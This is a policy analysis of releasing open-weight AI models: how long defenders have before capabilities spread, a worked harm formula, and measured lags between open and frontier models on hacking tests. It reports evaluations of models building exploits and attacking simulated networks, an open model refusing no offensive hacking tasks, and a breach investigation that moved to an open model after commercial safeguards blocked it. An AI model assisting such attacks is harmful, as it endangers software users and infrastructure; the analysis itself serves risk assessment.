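Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why costs fall and how this affects the gap between rich and poor developers. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on hardware that performs *h(i)* calculations, and the training method turns those calculations into performance *p = a(h(i))*. Both *h* and *a* improve over time.

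Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. AI chips were doubling in calculations per dollar about every two years, while better methods halved the calculations needed about every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, or 160 over four years, which is not far from the actual factor of over 200. The cost of training language models seems to have fallen similarly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

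Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient AI training. Through the *access effect*, more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The biggest spenders also advance, because the same budget buys more performance, which is the *performance effect*. By the time a small company can train a model that finds software flaws, the leading developer probably has one that finds harder flaws. The leader can search widely used programs and help their makers fix the flaws it finds before attackers have the weaker model.

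This lead helps defenders only if it is large and the extra performance is useful. Sometimes extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left later developers little room to improve. Even then, a rich developer could run more copies for defence. The lead will be smaller against a hostile state than against a lone criminal. Defenders may also need legal permission, since a system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

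Above all, the target has to be defensible. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. Where attackers have such an advantage, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the capability itself. Toner gives restriction a smaller role.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people no longer have to wait for training a similar model to become cheap. Defenders lose whatever remained of that time to prepare, which is nearly all of it if the model is at the frontier when released and none if a substitute is already available.

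### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide availability. Toner supports limited efforts to do this, and she values the practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is close to her own view.

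The other way is to start preparing sooner, once defenders clearly foresee a capability, even if no model fully has it yet. Toner therefore welcomes trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people trying to make biological weapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this a clear enough forecast, and wrote in April 2025 that the buffer for that capability had already begun. By the autumn of 2026, defenders had had about a year and a half to prepare.

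She suggests using this time to teach infrastructure operators about coming attacks, build the hacking skills of frontier models into ordinary security software, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. She calls these suggestions a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a more systematic way to look for such measures. They divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation assumes that people already have the capability and acts on the other three.

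In their running example, a criminal tries to steal secret files from an arms manufacturer by using a model to write *spear-phishing* emails, which are tailored to trick particular employees.

The company can help *avoid* the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. Governments can discourage it with a credible threat of punishment. If the criminal sends the emails anyway, the company can *defend* itself by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in and sells the files to a foreign state, the company and its government can *remedy* some of the damage. False documents planted among the real ones would mislead the buyer. The government could also make working for that state less attractive to the company's staff, since the state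 may need their practical knowledge to understand the files.

None of these measures has to be very good by itself. If, to use invented numbers, the company halves the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, only an eighth of the expected damage remains. That would be an excellent result for ordinary crime, but an eighth of the expected damage from a pandemic could still be intolerable.

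Adaptation also protects against substitute models, because a company that secures its files well is safer from every equivalent model. But Bernardi and colleagues chose the particular measures in their examples to show how the method works, and do not vouch for them.

Tse and colleagues would judge whether a model is too dangerous to publish partly by how much harm society can absorb at the time, which depends in part on this kind of preparation. But a developer cannot publish weights only in the countries that are ready, and a release that is safe enough for a country with well-defended hospitals may be too dangerous for its neighbours.

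### The case against extraordinary restrictions

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan make a more political argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it acts ahead of evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

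They argue that restricting access to AI would gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and limit access even to closed models, and it might want similar powers over the next powerful technology. This approach would also depend on a single barrier, so if someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

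Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds other software huge amounts of odd input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download one. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such transitions can be painful. They acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now, and in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

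The precedent of fuzzers is encouraging, but turning a flaw they find into an attack usually still takes a skilled person. GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox, so newer models may reduce the skill an attacker needs much more than fuzzers did.

For biology, the essay recommends controls on the steps that follow a model's advice, such as buying materials and ordering DNA. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds a reason to control physical supplies: attackers may make a model more useful by combining it with sensitive biological data, which no check on the model alone would catch.

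Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest restriction. In practice, they therefore disagree only slightly with Toner. They disagree more with Pilz and colleagues, who think some capabilities may favour attackers too heavily for resilience to be enough.

### Open models as defensive tools

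Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July breach, which supporters of open models cite as a case where publishing models helped defenders. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. After AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

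After the safeguards on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun containing and reconstructing the attack with open-source models before the two companies made contact. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other security teams to test their commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency, and to keep an open model available.

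This is good evidence that open models can help investigate an attack. It is weaker evidence that they prevent attacks, because Hugging Face does not say which model its monitoring used. The developer of a closed model could solve part of the problem by relaxing its filters for trusted investigators, but keeping the stolen credentials in-house is harder with a commercial service. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

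The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. In the same week, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Neither report shows whether attackers or defenders gain more. Z.ai's figure also counts flaws found rather than fixed, and a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it.

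### Whether defenders will be ready in time

The buffer may be too short. In July 2026 AISI found that the hacking abilities of leading open models matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A few weeks may be enough for a large software company to fix its products, as Lawfare suggests, but vaccines and resilient infrastructure take much longer. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

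Her answer is to start early, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that a short delay makes investment in resilience more urgent. Both replies are sensible, and a short buffer also weakens the case for relying on restriction. But they show only that preparing is worthwhile, and the preparations could still finish too late, so an extra year before release is very valuable where a defence takes years to build.

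Defenders may also fail to use the time they have. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Aspen Digital found that the frontier models of 2026 had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. Governments may be especially slow to build resilience because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan give this difference as a reason why restriction is politically tempting.

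The best reply is that many defences do not need everyone to act. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits, not only because people took more care crossing the road. Similarly, a DNA supplier that screens its orders protects people who have never heard of the risk. Toner notes that local governments and companies can start without waiting for an international agreement. The reply is strongest where a few organisations control something an attacker needs, and much weaker where thousands of hospitals must each replace old equipment.

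This view is hardest to defend if several threats arrive together. Toner says she does not "particularly like our chances" if new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI all come within a few years. Some preparations would help with more than one of these. A hospital with backup power, for example, can keep working whatever caused the outage. Other preparations would compete for the same officials and money, and a buffer long enough to prepare for one threat could be too short to prepare for all three.

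## Where the three views part: a worked estimate

Someone who calls a release permanent in effect is often thinking of a pathogen, while someone who expects the danger to fade is often thinking of software. Once they discuss the same model and the same kind of attack, most of their disagreement comes down to four quantities:

- How long it would take for a substitute to exist without this release. People who think one release changes little expect a few months.
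- How quickly defenders repair the targets. Toner's case for adaptation depends mostly on this.
- What share of the targets nobody ever repairs. The larger it is, the stronger the case that a release is permanent in effect.
- How the model's usefulness to attackers changes after release. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that users can modify an open model or transfer its abilities to a smaller one, so it may become more useful than it was on the first day.

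### A formula for the added harm

The formula below combines the four quantities. It is an illustration with invented inputs, so its results do not predict the harm from any real model.

Added harm = H × ∫₀ᵀ u(t) × s(t) dt

H is the harm the model would cause in a month if every target were still exposed. T is the number of months from the release until a substitute arrives. The model's usefulness after t months is u(t), which equals 1 if nothing has changed since release, and s(t) is the share of targets still exposed. The integral adds up the months but gives less weight to those in which fewer targets are exposed. A month with half the targets exposed throughout counts as half a month of full exposure. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) calculate harm similarly in *The Oracle's Gambit*, multiplying the damage from an attack by the share of systems without the fix.

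Suppose the model's usefulness stays constant, defenders never repair 10% of the targets, and the exposed part of the other 90% halves every three months. After t months, the exposed share is s(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(t/3), and its integral over the T months before a substitute arrives is about 0.1T + 3.9 × (1 − 0.5^(T/3)). If a substitute arrives after six months, the release adds about 3.5 months' worth of full-exposure harm, compared with 6 if defenders could repair nothing. If it arrives after twelve months, the release adds about 4.9 months' worth, compared with 12 without repairs.

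Doubling the wait for a substitute adds little in the repairable case because defenders have already fixed most of the targets. The targets they eventually repair contribute at most 3.9 months, however late the substitute comes. The neglected 10% adds a tenth of a month every month, and it accounts for half the total if no substitute appears for a little over three years. A release can therefore do most of its harm early and still have a small permanent effect, which is probably the most defensible meaning of AISI's word "persistent".

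The assumed 10% is close to the 9% that *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports for the long tail of unrepaired flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The assumed speed of repair is harder to check against such records because they start after someone has identified the flaw, while the formula starts at the model's release, when defenders may still have to find the flaws.

A new technique that made the model twice as useful from the third month would also raise the six-month figure, from 3.5 to 4.8 in the repairable case and from 6 to 9 in the other.

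### Whose substitute, and when

Nobody knows in advance when a substitute will arrive. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models it as having the same probability of arriving in every period. If the wait is random in this way but still averages six months, the expected harm in the repairable example falls from 3.5 to about 2.9. This is because an early substitute removes months when most targets are exposed, while a late one adds months when few are. If the targets can't be repaired, every month adds the same harm, so the expected harm stays at 6.

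The wait also depends on the attacker. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights or buy access through an intermediary, but an occasional criminal may have to wait for a model that is free and easy to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Someone with one graphics card could hardly use it in place of a small model, even if it is much more capable.

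In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which is about AI research in general, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) place the attackers who gain most from publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use published work but could not have produced it themselves. They observe that weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. Looking only at the most capable attackers, who have other options, would understate a release's importance.

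### Repair before release

Defenders can also begin repairs before the weights are public, if the developer gives them early access or a closed model already has the same ability. Six months of repairs before release, at the assumed speed, would leave about a third of the targets exposed on release day. If a substitute then arrived six months after the release, the added harm would be about 1.3 months instead of 3.5. The added harm for targets that can't be repaired would still be 6 months.

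There is some evidence that early access helps defenders find and fix more flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, finds that firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. The firms with early access fixed each reported flaw about as quickly as before.

Landolt and colleagues explain that a head start might matter more than the strength of the model because an attacker only has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it. In their simulations, giving both sides steadily better models made attacks more frequent and barely reduced the damage, because attackers still finished first. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders 24 weeks early cut the frequency of attacks by about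 a fifth. The direction of this result is more believable than the exact figure, because the simulations relied on an assumed penalty for each week of delay and on estimates of each side's capability from AI models playing five kinds of security expert.

A head start helps little if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute. A year of exclusive access gives defenders only an 11% chance of finishing first, and even unlimited exclusive access would barely raise it.

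### Two effects of a short lag

The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. A short lag gives defenders less time before attackers have the first open model. It usually also means that developers are close in capability, so a substitute for that model soon follows.

The table uses the same repair speed as before. Defenders start work when the closed model appears, the first open model follows after the lag, and a second follows after another lag of the same length. The two-year totals start when the closed model appears and cover harm from all the open models together. All figures are in months of full-exposure harm.

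| Lag | Added by first release, most targets repairable | Two-year total, most targets repairable | Added by first release, none repairable | Two-year total, none repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 2.8 | 6 | 18 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 12 | 12 |

When most targets are repairable, shortening the lag from twelve months to three hardly changes what the first release adds. The substitute arrives sooner, but defenders have also repaired less by the time of the release, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The public's total, however, almost triples. When no target is repairable, the same change cuts what the first release adds to a quarter and raises the total from 12 to 21.

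A developer could therefore show that its release added less danger than a similar release would have a few years earlier, even though the public was now in more danger overall. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking supports both the claim that one release changes little and Toner's worry that defenders will run out of time.

The two intervals can differ. Suppose a developer publishes three months after the closed model but a year before any other open developer. Defenders then have little time to prepare, and attackers get a model that has no open substitute until the next release. In the repairable example, this release would add about 3.0 months, more than twice any figure in that column.

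### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average harm, which is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A 1% chance each month of an attack that kills 100,000 people has the same average as 1,000 deaths every month, but governments have a chance to respond in time only when the deaths are steady. Commey adds a separate penalty for irreversible losses, but someone still has to choose its size.

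Attackers also adapt. The formula assumes that harm falls in proportion to the share of targets still exposed, so the last 10% suffer 10% of the original harm. If a ransomware gang that can no longer break into banks turns to hospitals, the last 10% could suffer much more. Attackers can also study fixes to find the flaws they repair. In the simulations by Landolt and colleagues, attackers' reliance on this method peaked at 21% with one flaw to attack and at 54% with two. With two flaws, attackers could study the fix for one while the defender was still working on the other.

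The formula leaves out benefits. In Commey's model, a release most helps whoever would otherwise have waited longest for a similar model. With his illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year without the release, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders. The release therefore helps defenders slightly more, if both groups find the model equally useful. But casual criminals with no other source would gain almost the whole benefit of the model, which could easily reverse the overall result.

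Commey tried about 2,000 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, and keeping the model closed indefinitely came out best in 18%. When he narrowed or widened the ranges of his assumptions, the 18% figure varied from 8% to 32%, so these percentages mostly reflect the ranges he chose. He lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long skilled attackers need to get a substitute and how many attackers act only because a model is freely available.

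Finally, one release may lead to others if rival developers build on the published model and produce substitutes sooner. Using the actual date of the first substitute would then understate the harm of the original release, because the release itself brought that date forward. The formula instead uses the date a substitute would have appeared without the release, but it still leaves out the harm done by the later models.

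### Why software's disclosure rules do not always apply

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish the details later, often after 90 days. When OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software industry's name for this practice. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws.

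Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that these lessons apply to AI. Publication helps defenders only if an effective remedy exists and can spread at a reasonable cost. Software often meets both conditions, but their other examples do not:

- Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, so knowing how to make a virus does not guarantee a defence against it.
- In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time.
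- A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.
- Criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and it would be costly to make people stop relying on voices.

These targets stay almost fully exposed, so in the formula every month before a substitute appears counts nearly in full. Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and they expected AI misuse to exploit social habits more than software. Models that are good at hacking may not belong to the easier case, because a maker who receives a report of a flaw knows what to fix, while attackers can use a published model to look for flaws that no maker knows about.

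Even within software, the usual rules are becoming less reliable. According to Landolt and colleagues, they work if attackers do not already know the flaw, if makers can fix it before someone else finds it, and if turning a fix into an attack takes longer than installing it. AI makes each condition less likely to hold. The time needed to turn a fix into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

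Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that somebody else would have published anyway, though they do allow for what attackers could discover for themselves. They want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" On that view, the count of added harm should not stop when another developer releases an open model. If every developer could hold back for two years, the repairable example would give 6.3 months instead of 3.5, and the unrepairable one 24 instead of 6. A government considering a rule for all developers should use the larger figures. One developer acting alone cannot make the others wait, so the smaller figures describe what its own decision would change.

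## How soon open models match the frontier

The worked estimate used lags of three, six and twelve months. Most lags researchers have measured since October 2025 are between three and seven months, though tests that developers cannot easily train for suggest longer lags. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about a year is now too old to use.

### Matching scores across dates

To measure the lag, researchers give many models the same tests and record the best score any closed model had reached by each date. For each open model, they then find the last date when the best closed model scored no higher. If an open model from June scores the same as the best closed model of February, the lag is four months.

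The same results also give a gap in points, the best closed score on a given day minus the best open one, which can change even when the gap in months doesn't. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Kimi K2.6 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025, 153.5). On these scores alone, it was about five months behind. It also trailed GPT-5.4 Pro, a closed model from March, by about 6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points. The gap in months hardly changed, because it was still counted from November, when closed models passed Kimi K2.6's level.

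The worked estimate uses the gap in months as its lag. The gap in points measures the lead that Pilz and colleagues hope defenders will use. After a big jump at the frontier, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months can grow by at most one day per day. A lag measured soon after such a jump is therefore a poor guide to how long open models will take to match the new frontier.

### General ability

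In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

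Epoch AI compared the best open model with the closed frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

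The increase from three months to four doesn't show that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras. They timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, using benchmarks from that era. An open model needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. Three eras are very few for a trend, and they chose the benchmarks partly by taste,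 but their figures for the current era are close to Epoch's, which measure something slightly different.

The lag can be longer for other abilities and for users limited to consumer hardware. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind the frontier on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For a lone criminal with one card, that figure is more relevant than the lag of the largest open models.

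### Hacking: the UK and US government tests

In July 2026, AISI measured models' hacking ability in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, such as a data analyst, and eight would normally require someone with ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

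AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had models attempt a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

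AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these results. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given a range of six to ten months. But the newer range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best model at hacking when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag there must be more than seven months.

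The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability on a par with Opus 4.6's, a lag of about four months. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was closest to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI combined its benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which problems it solves and how hard they are.

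Even with a lag of four months, the difference in scores can be very large. One of CAISI's hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, while the closed models from April, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, earned 41% and 57%.

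### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading US systems in hacking by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The lag is longer on Epoch AI's hacking index, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

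If open models trail the frontier by four months, the best open models in August would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If the lag is six to seven months, they would only match the frontier models of January or February, and no open model would have matched Mythos Preview yet.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both models are strong at building complete attacks without help. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in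 none. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see open models, but its ExploitBench comparison uses a public benchmark that others can rerun.

GLM-5.3 did much worse in longer attacks. Irregular, a security research firm, gave it 13 simulated multi-stage operations, and it completed three at least once. The Straits Times reports that this is Irregular's best result for any open model, and that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a result of 12 of 12 in another closed assessment. The sets of operations differed, and without results for older closed models nobody can convert the difference into a lag in months.

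Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from the summer, scores about the same as GLM-5.3 on a general index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It scores higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model from June, on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because benchmarks reflect real work imperfectly. AISI has said it will test Kimi K3 on the same hacking tasks as GLM-5.2.

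| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, since 2023 | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tasks such as coding and research | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
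| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026, as The Straits Times reports | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

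None of these figures covers the newer Mistral Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why the lags differ

The measured lag between open and frontier models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test. A developer can train a model on the problems in a public benchmark, or on close imitations, and raise the model's score more than its ability to do real work. Epoch suspects that open developers do this more than closed ones, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short.

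CAISI's results fit that suspicion. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were only six percentage points apart. The gap on PortBench may be wider partly because the test is harder, since models tend to score similarly on easy tests.

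An informal comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models roughly four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Several of the private benchmarks were not completely private, and much of the older data came from developers' own reports, so the exact size of the difference is not very reliable. The finding that open models lag further on private benchmarks is more believable, because Epoch and CAISI also saw signs of it.

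Memorised material can distort hacking tests too. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source programs, the model reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined, Qazinform reports. The test did not forbid this, and an attacker targeting the same programs would also benefit from the model's memory. But the test results probably exaggerate how well GLM-5.3 would do on a company's private code.

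Longer tasks also tend to show longer lags, as in AISI's two tests of GLM-5.2. Small differences in reliability on each step compound over many steps. In a hypothetical example, a model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish a 32-step attack in about 52% of attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time would finish in about 19%, even though the two would look almost the same on single steps. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks, but real intrusions have many steps, and Irregular's results also suggest that lags are longer on longer tasks.

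Researchers normally count from a closed model's release, although the model may have existed for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They put the delay for Fable 5 at only 114 days, even assuming that Mythos had finished training by mid-February. Epoch leaves out models without enough public test results, so a closed company's best unreleased system does not count towards the frontier. A measure of how far open developers trail in skill should include the time between training and release. The time defenders have to prepare depends more on when they can first use the closed model, which for Mythos Preview was April, and then only for Anthropic's partners.

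Developers of open models sometimes delay releases too. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing, a short delay compared with those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Companies that host open models sometimes run them with small faults, which lower the scores and lengthen the apparent lag. To avoid this, CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, ran them on servers it controlled, and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results. AISI did not use the developers' own services or make a special effort to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. Attackers who tune a model for hacking could get more from it than AISI did.

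These differences probably explain much of the disagreement over GLM-5.3. NIST estimated that the model was four months behind the frontier, while Barry estimated six to seven months using different benchmarks. That gap is not surprising, since changing only the rule for a match moved the lag on Epoch's general index from four months to six.

### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that the best open model in the autumn of 2026 trails the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The lag is closer to four months for short, well-defined tasks and closer to seven, or longer, for long attacks. Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5, summarised in agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, is also in this range. Weaker open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro trail by more. In general ability, the lag is four to six months on public benchmarks, but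 it may be closer to eight to ten months on work that developers have not trained for. All of these estimates are near or below the short end of the 6 to 18 months that Lambert expected in April 2026.

Across this range, total harm changes proportionally less than the lag does. At the repair speed used in the worked estimate, all open models together cause harm over two years equal to about 3.5 months of full exposure if the lag is four months, and about 2.5 months if it is seven. If defenders can repair nothing, the totals are 20 and 17 months.

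Applying the range to biology would be a mistake. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. A general index is a weak substitute for tests of biological ability. These lags also don't cover fraud, persuasion or image-making.

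The worked estimate also depends on how long it takes for another open model of similar ability to appear. For general ability, this wait has been short. In about ten weeks, three companies released models that scored within two points of each other on Epoch's index: DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5, December 2025), Kimi K2.5 (148.2, January 2026) and GLM-5 (146.6, February 2026). The wait can be longer for a specific harm. Kimi K3 roughly equals GLM-5.3 in general ability, but GLM-5.3 was still the top open model on Epoch's hacking index in mid-October, two months after its release. An attacker who wanted the best open hacking model may have had no equal substitute for at least those two months.

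### Why a past lag may not hold for the next jump

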